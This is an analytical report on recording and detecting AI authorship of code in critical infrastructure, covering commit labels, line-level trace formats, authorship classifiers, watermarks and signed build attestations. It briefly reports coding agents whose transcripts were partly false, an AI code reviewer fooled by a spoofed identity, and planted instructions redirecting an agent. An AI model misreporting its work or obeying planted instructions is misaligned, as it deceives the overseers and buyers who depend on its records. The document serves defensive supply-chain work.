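Suppose that a coding agent adds 40 lines to the software for a substation controller. A developer, Ana, commits them with a label naming the agent. She then rewrites 10 of the lines by hand and commits again without a label. The project squashes both commits into one when it merges them. A year later her colleague Ben reorganizes the file and moves all 40 lines, unchanged, to a new one. Different records would then give quite different accounts of the same lines:

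| Record | Before the merge | After the merge | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary git blame | 40 lines by Ana | 40 lines by Ana | 40 lines by Ben |
| Label in the commit message | 30 lines with AI help, 10 without | 40 lines with AI help if the label survives, otherwise none | No label |
| Agent Trace | 30 lines by the model, 10 mixed or missing | Missing unless a tool makes a new record | Missing unless a tool makes a new record or the content hashes match |
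| Git AI | 30 lines by the model, 10 by Ana | The same, if the log survives as claimed | Uncertain |

After the merge, the label is less precise because it also covers the 10 lines Ana rewrote. All 40 lines still count as AI-written, but an investigator might want to know that a person rewrote a quarter of them.

Squashing causes a different problem for Agent Trace. To look up a line, a tool uses git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then searches for that commit's record. Squashing creates a new commit with a new identifier, but the existing records still refer to the old ones. Cursor has not settled how tools should handle this. It notes in its repository that Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same when commits are rewritten, but this doesn't help the many projects that use Git's own identifiers.

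Content hashes can find a passage that has moved, but only if its text hasn't changed. A hash of the agent's original 40 lines would stop matching once Ana edited any of them. Her 10 edits, if scattered, could split the remaining 30 lines into as many as 11 passages, each needing its own hash. Those hashes would also stop matching if Ben changed the indentation.

The uncertainty with Git AI arises because Ben's reorganization is an ordinary new commit, not one of the history rewrites that the toolmaker lists. If Ben had an agent move the code, the log might even record the agent as the author of lines it only copied, including lines a person wrote.

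The original information may still be recoverable. Git can search for moved lines on request, and in this simple case the search would lead back to Ana's merged commit and any surviving label. An investigator could also start from the label and follow the code forward. But after several reorganizations, the investigator would have to piece the code's history together, and an operator with a faulty model in its supply chain would have to repeat this for every affected passage.

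### Missing and unreliable records

All of these records depend on a person or tool reporting that AI was used. As Git AI argues, a report from the agent is better than a guess based on the finished code. But the extension may have nothing to record when a developer copies code from a chatbot's web page into an editor or uses an agent the extension doesn't support. Agents also sometimes write a script that writes the code. Cursor says that tools should credit such code to the agent, but lets toolmakers decide how.

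An agent's report can also be false, as parts of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were, so a contractor should run the recorder where the agent can't tamper with it.

Ordinary work can also destroy accurate records. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote in July that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines before applying patches. According to Git AI, its notes travel with copies of the repository, but Git does not copy notes by default, so whether they do depends on how people have set up their copies.

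Links to conversations are even more fragile. The example in the Agent Trace specification points to Cursor's servers. A substation controller may stay in service for decades, and in that time Cursor might delete the conversation or close. Engineers on an isolated military network couldn't open the link at all. A supplier that wants this evidence to last would have to keep its own copy.

### Forged and signed records

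Git does not check that the name on a commit is genuine, so a false name can mislead both people and AI code reviewers. In April 2026, researchers at Manifold Security got a reviewer running on Claude to accept malicious code by making the commit appear to come from a trusted developer, according to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*.

This demonstration involved forging a person's identity, but AI labels are no harder to forge. Anyone who can write a commit message can credit an agent that did nothing or leave out one that wrote all the code. A saboteur might credit a model falsely to shift blame onto it, or leave one out to avoid extra scrutiny.

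Digital signatures can prevent part of this. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody changes the signed commit. A project can require a valid signature from an approved key and tell its reviewers, human or AI, to ignore the displayed name. It can also give each agent a separate key and check that the key matches the agent named in the label.

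A signature identifies the key used to sign a commit, but it does not prove that the label is true. A developer can sign a commit that omits the AI's role, and a thief or an agent with access to the developer's key can sign in the developer's name. The signatures on Ana's two commits also would not cover the rewritten commit that replaces them.

A similar problem ended Blake's proposal for signed AI records in the Linux kernel. It would have added an optional label, Acted-By, with a signature covering the state of the whole source tree. But kernel developers send patches by email, and the code has usually changed by the time maintainers apply them. Blake (2026) conceded that this would invalidate the signatures on most patches and withdrew the proposal in April 2026.

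Another approach makes records harder to change afterward. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a system that saves each prompt with the code change it produced. It stores the full record in a file-sharing network and puts a fingerprint of it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can easily rewrite. If the developer's company later altered the record, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

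Santos tested the system on 50 artificial changes in a local simulator, where saving one took a median of 0.54 seconds. From this test he estimated fees of $18 to $35 for 10,000 records, or less than half a cent each. He also put 14 records on a public test network. At the fee rate used there, the last would have cost about 30 cents, roughly a hundred times the estimate. However, fees on a test network are not a reliable guide to real ones. One person ran each test once, so these results show only that the system works on a small scale.

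The system cannot detect a record that was false from the start. Someone could invent a prompt, attach it to code from another source, and put a valid fingerprint on the blockchain. Its records are also public by default, so a defense contractor would have to encrypt them or keep them on a private network. For a company that only needs to prove when a record existed, Santos recommends established timestamping and logging services, which are cheaper and more mature.

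### The argument over recording origin

Spinellis argues that knowing the origin of code can help engineers find the root cause of a fault and other faults with the same cause. If a power company learned that one version of a model regularly leaves out a safety check, it could check the code that version wrote first. This is the best reason to record AI authorship in critical software, and the records need to include the model's name and version for this to work.

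The kernel's maintainers mostly wanted the label to help them review patches. In the July debate, one of them dismissed statistics and wanted only a signal for how to review the patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, said in a message quoted by Jori Koolstra that the label was already useful for many patches, but by October he supported removing it. A reviewer who sees only "LLM" knows to look carefully, but the word is almost useless for tracing code to one faulty model. The kernel project had therefore given up most of the label's value for tracing two months before dropping it.

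Two kernel developers raised practical objections to naming the model. Christian Brauner (2026), a maintainer, complained that the history was becoming free advertising for AI companies and questioned what anyone would do with the details. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some contributors might use unreleased models whose names were still secret. A contractor could solve both problems by keeping the record private, but an open project has nowhere private to keep one.

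Assigning responsibility is a weaker reason to label code. The kernel's rules already make the person who submits a patch fully responsible for it, and agents may not add the Signed-off-by line, which certifies that person's right to submit it. Under Apache's draft, the committer is likewise responsible whether or not AI generated the code. A label might help explain a mistake or support a complaint to the model's developer, but it should not excuse the person who approved the code.

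LPAR, a personal blog, points out that the US Copyright Office expects applicants to separate their own work from AI-generated material, so a project that cannot tell them apart may find it harder to defend its copyright. LPAR also predicts that Linux's license will become unenforceable. This seems exaggerated, since Linux contains decades of human-written code and LPAR admits that the law is unsettled.

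The main opposing argument is that all code should meet the same standard. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wants developers to understand their code and doesn't care which tools they use. In the October debate, he joked that developers should also have to give up compilers to prove they understand their programs.

The comparison is a good argument against banning AI, as Torvalds intended, but a weaker one against keeping records. Engineers can check which compiler built a running Linux kernel, which helps them find affected systems when that compiler turns out to have a bug. They can apply one standard to all code and still want to know which tool produced it.

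Labels can also mislead. During the July debate, one participant asked how much AI help should count, since the same label could describe a patch that a model wrote from a single prompt and one that a person had checked line by line. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, suggested listing what the AI had done, such as design, coding or tests. Such a list would be more informative, but someone would still have to report it honestly.

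At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests with an AI label drew more human comments and took longer to merge. The extra scrutiny may be worthwhile, but developers can avoid it by not disclosing their use of AI. Brauner observed that most contributors outside the kernel's core group don't disclose it. If reviewers treat unlabeled code as safer, the label does harm because it directs their attention to the people who followed the rule.

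Bans probably make this worse, since disclosing AI use then means admitting to a violation. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. If so, the spread of coding agents on GitHub suggests that many contributors use AI anyway.

The Linux kernel project's experience is good evidence that a voluntary label does not work in a project with thousands of independent contributors. It is much weaker evidence about a defense contractor, which can choose its developers' tools, install a recorder on their computers, and reject commits without a valid record. The contractor could trace most of its own new code at a reasonable cost, but it would have no comparable record for the Linux kernel its software runs on, or for code its developers wrote before the recorder was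 running.

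## Inferring AI authorship from finished code

If nobody recorded which code AI wrote, an investigator has to look for traces in the code itself. A classifier can compare it with known examples of human and AI-written code, or check for patterns typical of a particular AI agent. A toolmaker can make its model hide a watermark in the code as it is generated, so that it can be identified later. A search of a model's training data can find similar code, but this doesn't establish whether AI wrote the code under investigation. These methods normally start from source code, so they are more useful to a contractor than to a utility that receives a finished device.

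### Classifiers

Researchers build a classifier by adjusting a model until it correctly labels many pieces of code whose authors they know. The classifier then gives each new piece of code a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count the code as AI-written. Detectors built for ordinary prose are a poor substitute. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code and found that they struggled with its different structure.

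*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect AI-written code. The organizers supplied 500,000 labeled pieces of code for algorithmic problems, in Python, Java and C++. The team fine-tuned existing language models to answer 1 or 0 to the question of whether a machine had generated the code. Their program picks the digit to which the model gives the higher probability. On 100,000 further examples of the same kind, one of these models wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of the human-written code and missed 0.8 percent of the AI-written code.

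Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged code that is AI-written with the share of AI-written code that the classifier finds. They often calculate it for human code as well and average the two scores. A perfect classifier scores 1. The team's best model scored 0.996 on familiar code but only 0.789 on the final test, which included other programming languages and other kinds of software. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a similar drop in the same competition, from 0.993 to 0.845.

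Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. Another of the competition's tasks was to name the family of models that wrote the code, and people had written 88.4 percent of the examples. A classifier that Chauhan and Nur trained in the standard way had an accuracy of 88.4 percent but an F1 score of 0.086, apparently because it labeled nearly everything as human-written.

### New languages, new models and mixed code

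In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) measured how much classifiers' performance depends on whether the code resembles their training data. They trained a range of classifiers on algorithmic code in three languages, then tested them on six more languages and on research code and general-purpose software. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Kind of software | Familiar language | New language |
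|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research and general-purpose software | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Random guessing would have scored about 0.46 on the test as a whole. Some of the simpler classifiers evidently labeled everything AI-written, which is wrong for most samples when most of the code is human-written. The neural classifiers had learned to rely on stock phrases from programming contests, which don't help with other software. Orel's team was not trying to build the best possible detector, and the competition entries did much better on a similar test. Still, the code in a substation controller looks nothing like a contest solution. A supplier would have to train a classifier for such code on similar code whose authorship is recorded, and it lacks those records.

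The programming language also affects detection, though less than the kind of software does. One classifier in *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) misclassified 14 percent of the examples in C++ and Java, which it was trained on, and 19 percent of those in C, which it was not. Another misclassified 38 percent of the JavaScript examples. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) found a particularly large drop in performance for Go.

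Classifiers are especially bad at identifying which model wrote the code, which an operator needs to know if one model is compromised. The best classifier that Orel and colleagues tested correctly attributed 81 percent of the OpenAI code, but only 18 percent of the code from Google's Gemini models and 7 percent of DeepSeek's. It misclassified almost half of the output of StarCoder, a family of open models, as human-written. Across all the classifiers, the average score was only 0.15 for models whose code they had trained on, and 0.05 for new models from the same families.

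New models also make trends in detection results hard to interpret. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that detectors flagged a falling share of the code in active projects, but the share may have fallen because the detectors miss more of what newer models write.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) gives two reasons why short AI-written passages are hard to detect. A score for a whole file averages a few AI-written lines with all the human-written ones around them. A model that fills a gap in somebody's file also picks up that person's naming and layout, which makes its lines less distinctive. The paper proposes scoring individual lines and blocks as well as files, which addresses the averaging but not the imitation.

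Orel's team also tested human code that a model had rewritten or completed. Their best classifier labeled 58 percent of it fully AI-written and only 39 percent mixed. The team counts the 58 percent as errors, but either label is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a model substantially changed the code. By that standard, the classifier missed only 2 percent. However, it also flagged AI involvement in 23 percent of the purely human code. The samples did not include model drafts that a person had reworked.

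### Using a detector to enforce a ban

Suppose that a buyer prohibits AI-written code and checks deliveries with a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. These are fairly generous assumptions for unfamiliar code. In a delivery of 10,000 files, the result depends heavily on how many of them AI wrote:

| AI-written share | AI-written files flagged | Human files flagged | Flags that are right |
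|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 350 of 7,000 | 88.5% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 48.6% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15.4% |
| 0% | None | 500 of 10,000 | 0% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row, but as the AI-written share falls, there are more human-written files for it to flag wrongly. A flag is therefore less likely to be correct the more closely a supplier obeys the ban. A supplier that obeyed it completely would face 500 false accusations and, without records of how its developers worked, would have trouble refuting any of them.

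A second detector would be of limited help because detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Orel and colleagues found human-written code that all of their classifiers flagged as AI-generated. They saw no signs of AI authorship in it, but it differed from the human code in the training data.

The buyer could give up on individual files and estimate the total instead. If the detector flags 925 of the 10,000 files, or 9.25 percent, then:

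- Flags beyond the expected false alarms: 9.25 − 5 = 4.25 percent
- Difference between the two flag rates: 90 − 5 = 85 percent
- Estimated AI-written share: 4.25 ÷ 85 = 5 percent

This works only if the buyer knows the false alarm rate for this supplier's code. If the rate were 9.25 percent, a supplier that had used no AI would produce the same 925 flags. Because error rates vary so much between kinds of software, a buyer would be unwise to reject a delivery or penalize anyone on this evidence, but it could reasonably use the flags to decide which files to ask about.

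### The habits of particular agents

Agents are easier to recognize from how they describe their work than from their code. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) studies 33,580 pull requests from five agents. Its program first deletes the labels, links and names that identify the agents. It then converts the title, description, commit messages, added code and 41 measurements, such as the number of files changed, into lists of numbers. A small neural network learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together. The program assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest, or reports an unknown agent if none is near.

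The F1 score was 0.96 when weighted by how common each agent was, and 0.84 when all five agents counted equally. It was 0.98 for OpenAI's Codex but only 0.56 for Claude Code. On a more balanced sample, the score was 0.89 using only the written descriptions and commit messages, and 0.59 using only the code. Codex writes very little, Claude Code writes long, structured commit messages, and 97 percent of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan". Such traits can be misread. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) listed multi-line commit messages as a signature of Codex, although Codex stands out for its brevity.

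The text-only version of the program still worked fairly well on new projects, where its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and on pull requests from later months, where it fell to 0.93. But its score for Claude Code on those later pull requests was only 0.43. The full program also separated AI-written from human pull requests with a score of 0.89, or 0.65 when it used only the code. Removing an agent's labels to hide its involvement barely affects the result for most agents, but it makes Claude Code much harder to identify. Ghaleb points out that a determined person could also disguise an agent's habits.

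He tested on equal numbers of human and AI-written pull requests, which avoids the problem the buyer in the example faces. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, used realistic proportions. They took 2.7 million recent commits, 5.9 percent of them signed by agents, masked the signatures, and tested detectors on projects not used in training. The best detector found half of the agents' commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. That works out to wrongly flagging about 6 percent of the human commits, so the 5 percent in the example is plausible.

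The true result may be somewhat better. The researchers counted every commit without a recognized signature as human, so some of the false alarms may be unsigned agent work. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 5 percent of the supposedly human pull requests in his data. However, people who conceal their use of AI may also edit its output more, and masking signatures does not reproduce that.

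Most of the signal for detecting agent commits came from the length of the commit message. A typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one in the same project, although human messages have been getting longer. Horikawa and colleagues therefore compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same project and month. They measured how often a detector gives the agent's commit the higher score, where 50 percent is chance. In this comparison, the best detector's result for Claude Code fell from 86 percent to 60 percent, and to 53 percent when it was given only the code.

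The same detector did little better than chance, at 52 percent, when Claude Code was missing from its training data. A simpler detector's performance also changed over time. Trained on commits from June 2025, it ranked Copilot's commits correctly 83 percent of the time in July, 61 percent the following May, and 78 percent in August 2026. The drop came when fewer commits carried Copilot's standard wording, so a change to a tool or to how a project merges code could make a detector less reliable.

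### Can anyone tell the difference?

Classifiers that misclassify less than 1 percent of familiar examples must be detecting a real difference between human and AI-written code. Sandelin's doubts about measuring AI-written code after the fact would therefore go too far if they meant that the two are indistinguishable.

But those examples were self-contained answers to algorithmic problems. The measurements come close to supporting Sandelin when the code is a modest change to a real project, has no message attached, and comes from an agent that was not in the detector's training data. Much of the maintenance of old industrial software consists of such changes. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code and all of them did poorly, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the code and not in one badly chosen method, although a better detector might find differences that the current ones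 miss. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review but cannot replace a record made when the code was written.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern deliberately added to a model's output, so detecting it does not depend on natural differences between human and AI code. Earlier schemes, such as SWEET from 2024, nudge the model toward a secret set of tokens at points where several tokens would work. They require access to the model's inner workings, so a contractor that pays to use a closed model cannot apply them.

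*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) avoids this problem by instructing the model to begin comments and the names of things such as variables with letters determined by a secret key. A program then tests whether the code works and whether the pattern is strong enough, and prompts the model to try again if either test fails. This takes about two rounds on average. Anyone with the key can later count the matching initials and calculate how likely such a count would be in ordinary code.

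Suppose that 55 percent of initials in ordinary code belong to the secret set. The chance that at least 18 of 20 names would have initials in the set is about 0.09 percent, so finding that many is strong evidence of a watermark. In a fragment with only five names, all five would have initials in the set about 5 percent of the time by chance. A short fragment therefore can't provide much evidence, however well the model followed its instructions.

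With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked programs, PromptMark caught between 87 and 97 percent of the marked ones in three of four tests, and 64 percent in the other. If the buyer's detector also wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human-written files, instead of 5 percent, 83 percent of its flags would be correct if 5 percent of files were AI-written. However, Fahad's team tested only short Python exercises written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which is a current model.

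Watermarks can also weaken or be removed. On the pairwise measure, PromptMark scored 98 percent on untouched code, 95 percent after light cleanup and 71 percent after heavier reworking. In languages such as C, compiling normally removes the comments and most of the names anyway.

A contractor could still find a watermark useful as a backup, since it is in the code itself and remains there when a project squashes its commits. If each model has its own key, the watermark can also show which model wrote the code. It does little to help enforce a ban, because code without a watermark may come from a person or from any model that doesn't add one.

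### Searching the training data

Models sometimes reproduce code from their training data, word for word or with different names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that takes a code fragment and returns a ranked list of possible sources. A model first converts every piece of code in the training collection into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar pieces get similar numbers. The tool does the same with the fragment and fetches the 100 nearest pieces. It then compares these with the fragment more carefully, using short fingerprints calculated from the text, as plagiarism checkers do.

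In a test on a collection of 100,000 pieces of code with renamed variables, the tool ranked the true source about as well as an established plagiarism checker for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4 percent better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. Its main advantage is speed, since the plagiarism checker slows down in proportion to the size of the collection. But the researchers took their fragments from the collection itself, so the test does not show how often either method could trace code written by a model.

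A perfect match between a code fragment and a model's training data would show only whose code the fragment resembles, since either a model or a person could have copied it from the same public project. Searching the training data is therefore useful for questions of copyright and licensing but is a poor test of AI authorship. It might also help after an attack, by showing whether a flaw in a contractor's code resembles something that somebody planted in the data. Investigators would need access to the data, and with a closed model they would have to rely on the developer to run the search.

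## Signed records of how software was built

A utility that buys a finished substation controller does not receive the labels and logs in the supplier's repository, or most of the traces that a detector looks for in source code. A signed build record can tie the controller's firmware to the exact version of the source it was built from, so that the supplier can look up whatever it recorded about that source.

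### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can confirm they have the same file by comparing hashes.

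An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about software. Like the label on a signed commit, it can be false even if the signature is valid.

### One build from start to finish

Suppose the controller's supplier is about to release version 3.2, which includes Ana's merged code. The build service, often a cloud platform such as GitHub Actions, turns the merged commit into a firmware file, calculates the file's hash and writes a statement about the build.

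The statement follows a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Its subject is the file, identified by its hash. The claims about the file are in a part called the predicate, and a label gives their type. For builds, the claims usually follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open security framework. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the main ones: who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies.

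Next, the build service signs the statement. If a supplier used one private key for years, a thief who obtained it could sign anything. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, avoids this with short-lived keys. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate linking a new key to that identity. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that the certificate names the repository, the file of build instructions, and the branch or tag.

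Sigstore also records the signature in a public log called Rekor. The entry shows that the signature was made before the certificate expired. The supplier can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

The utility receives the file with its attestation and checks that:

- the hash of the file matches the hash in the statement
- the signature and certificate are valid, and the log contains them
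- the certificate names the supplier's repository and build service
- the source version and build settings are the ones it expected

Checking the names is essential, because anyone can obtain a valid signature for a package of their own.

A defense contractor might need to keep its log private, but its customers would then have to trust whoever runs the log.

### Levels of assurance

SLSA grades how much a buyer can rely on these records. Its original scale covers builds, and version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a scale for source code (SLSA, 2025). The table combines the requirements in SLSA's *Source* with the summary of build levels in SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments*.

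| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A build record exists, but may be incomplete or untrustworthy | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted service ran the build and signed the record | The project keeps its full history, and the hosting system issues a record for each new version |
| 3 | Each build runs in isolation from all others | The hosting system continuously enforces the project's own rules |
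| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people agree to every change to protected branches |

Build Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in whom the buyer has to trust. At Level 2, a developer who can influence the build process can compromise the result. At Level 3, the build service must prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing its signing keys, so the buyer relies on the service rather than the developer. Buyers who require build provenance, as the Pentagon does, should therefore specify a level.

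None of the source levels requires a record of whether AI wrote a change. Source Level 4 still affects coding agents because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. Two people must approve a change that an agent submits under its own account, but only one other person must approve the same code if a developer submits it under their own name. This difference gives a hurried team a reason to hide the agent's involvement.

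A project can also exempt a "trusted robot" from review if nobody can alter the robot's identity or code alone. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. A coding agent might meet the condition and still be unsafe to exempt, since planted instructions can change what it does without changing its code.

### What a valid attestation proves

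If all the checks succeed, the utility knows that its file is the one the build service signed for, and that nobody has changed the file or the statement since. It also knows which commit the service reported using, and at Build Level 3 it has good reason to believe that report.

The attestation does not show who or what wrote the code in that commit, or whether the code is safe. If a model left a safety check out of Ana's 40 lines and a reviewer missed the omission, the attestation for version 3.2 would still be accurate. The dependencies could also contain malicious code, even if the attestation lists them correctly. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that attestations on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, identify who built a package but not which registry distributed it.

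Another organization can check a build independently if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. The organization builds the same commit on its own machines and compares the hashes. If a compromised build service had altered the file, the hashes would not match. No such test exists for authorship, because running the same prompt twice may produce different code, as the TODO Group (2026), an association of corporate open-source offices, points out. A buyer who wants to know which model wrote the code has to trust whoever recorded it.

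### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the packages stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. They also tried to spread through other packages the victims maintained. The attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

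The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations naming the correct repository and build process, because the attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's release process and published under its identity. According to SLSA (2026), the attestations were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. A customer who checked that the packages came from TanStack's usual build service would have accepted them.

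The signatures on these attestations were genuine, but the attestations did not meet Build Level 3, the highest build level in SLSA. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the service that ran the builds did not isolate them as Level 3 requires. Several reports described the attestations as Level 3, which would mean that the highest level had failed, but the SLSA project rejects that description. It says that a service meeting the Level 3 requirements would have blocked this route. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the requirements do rule out the kind of interference that occurred.

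Level 3 would still have left risks, because it guarantees only that the service built what the project's source and settings specified, not that the source and settings were safe. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 currently also requires developers to use a shared set of build instructions, so customers have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), while TanStack's own systems raised no alarm. The malicious code had accidentally broken some tests, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. SLSA notes that the release runs failed but still published packages. An alert for that combination would have been simple and useful, but standard attestation tools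 don't check for it.

One of the victims was Grafana Labs, whose software displays monitoring data. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no evidence of tampering with the code that Grafana delivers to users. If the attackers had changed that code before a normal release, Grafana's build service could have signed an accurate statement about the altered product.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

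npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, but most packages still lack them. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found attestations for between 2.0 and 6.6 percent of packages, depending on the registry. Between 14.7 and 42.4 percent had no valid link to a source repository, so a customer could not easily find the code to compare.

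Signed provenance is more common among packages that people use and update. Among npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and early September 2026, Santos-Grueiro found it for 51.4 percent of the popular ones and 25.9 percent of a roughly random selection. The other study's lower figures probably reflect the many abandoned packages in these registries. Neither study covers the C and C++ code in much control software. Developers usually get that code from outside these registries. There appears to be no published figure for defense or infrastructure suppliers.

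Less is known about how often anyone checks these records. The coding assistants in Shan's installation experiment almost never looked at evidence of origin. For human developers, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has since November 2025 offered a setting that blocks a new version of a package if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The setting is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found only 4,516 public GitHub repositories with it turned on. This is a minimum, since private projects may use it too.

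The check can block legitimate packages. In one version of pnpm, it blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Fourteen of those failures occurred because a maintainer had published a security fix for an older version of a widely used package by hand, without an attestation. The program could not distinguish this from an attack. More than a third of the projects using the setting had made exceptions to it.

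Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule would have flagged 17, all from packages that had previously published stronger evidence. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own, because the rule checks what kind of evidence a release has, not whether that evidence names the right repository. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41.

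The rule does not catch attacks like the one on TanStack. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions, probably including TanStack's 84, that attackers had published through a project's own approved process. The rule flagged none of them. A one-day delay would have protected customers from the TanStack packages, because researchers found them quickly. A utility can usually wait that long, unless it urgently needs a security fix.

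Thorough checking also takes a lot of work, since a large program may have thousands of dependencies. SLSA addresses this with a summary attestation, in which an organization the buyer trusts examines all the evidence and signs a single verdict. A defense ministry could do this for its suppliers, or an industry body could do it for small water companies that have no specialists.

### Attesting that AI wrote a change

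Several proposals would add AI authorship to these signed records. The simplest is to copy it from the commit message. *ADR 0005*, a design document from the small open-source project attested-delivery, proposes recording the AI tool, how it was used and a session identifier in the SLSA build record. The buyer would receive this information with the finished file, without needing access to the repository.

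The build service can confirm that a commit carries a label, but not that the label is true. Its signature might make an unreliable label look more trustworthy than it is. The tool that writes the labels also never blocks a commit, so a developer whose setup fails can keep committing code without labels.

*Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines a separate in-toto statement for each commit. The statement classifies the commit as human, AI-assisted or fully AI-written, and has fields for the tool, the model and the person who approved the change. It also estimates the human share of the work, which is hard to interpret without a record for individual lines. The statement contains a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. A contractor could therefore keep a prompt secret and later prove which one it used, provided that it kept a copy. A short or predictable prompt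 would be less safe, because an outsider could guess it and check the guess against the hash.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) describe the most complete system in *Agentic process evidence*. They work at JFrog, which sells Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents used to communicate in July. In their system, a recorder outside the agent's control keeps a log of each session, including prompts, replies and the tools the agent used. When code is committed, the recorder signs a statement that names the commit and lists the hashes of the session logs. A separate checkpoint verifies the signature and hashes before the code can be merged or deployed.

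Kainan and Hershman recommend issuing the statement only when a change reaches the project's main branch. In Ana's case, it would name the merged commit and cite the agent's session, so squashing her earlier commits would not affect it. The statement would not show that she had rewritten 10 of the 40 lines. Kainan and Hershman leave linking it to line-level records such as Agent Trace for later work.

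The system also includes a search from a particular model to the sessions that used it, and from there to the commits. Build attestations could extend the search to finished products. If the model that wrote Ana's code turned out to be compromised, the supplier could:

1. find the commits that the model contributed to
2. find the releases built from source that included those commits
3. send customers the hashes of the affected files

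The utility could then compare those hashes with the software on its controllers, without seeing any source code. This would be very useful, but only if every link survives for as long as the controllers remain in service. The comparison would also flag some releases from which people had since removed the model's code.

As specified, the records might not support this search. They must include an accountable owner and the name and version of the program running the agent, but the model is optional, so a buyer would have to insist on its inclusion.

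The proposal may not have been tried in practice, as Kainan and Hershman report no results. They acknowledge that the recorder misses any session that doesn't pass through it, such as a chatbot conversation on a developer's own phone. The supplier could reject every commit without a statement, but would then need statements for human work too. The "human" category in *Predicate Specification* would allow for these, but they would rely only on the developer's word.

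The value of an authorship attestation depends heavily on who signs it:

| Signer | What a buyer could verify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Build service | The file came from a commit with a certain AI label | Whether the label is true |
| Recorder next to the agent | Certain sessions are on record for the commit | Whether AI was also used elsewhere |
| Human reviewer | A particular person approved the change | How carefully they read it |
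| Model developer | A particular model generated a particular text | What happened to the text afterwards |

OpenFab, an experimental project that the TODO Group describes, has an agent write the code, runs a set of checks and produces a signed attestation if they succeed. A project can require several people to approve a change, and their approvals become part of the evidence. If the repository moves to another host, the attestation moves with it. A buyer can check the attestation offline, which would suit an isolated military network.

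A signature from the model's developer would be the strongest evidence that a model wrote something, because the buyer would not have to trust the supplier's recorder. This is not yet possible for code. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs passages of its models' reasoning, but only so that its own service can recognize them later. Signatures that outsiders could verify would need a further specification. Like content hashes, they would stop matching the code after any edit, and a supplier that wanted to hide its use of AI could leave them out.

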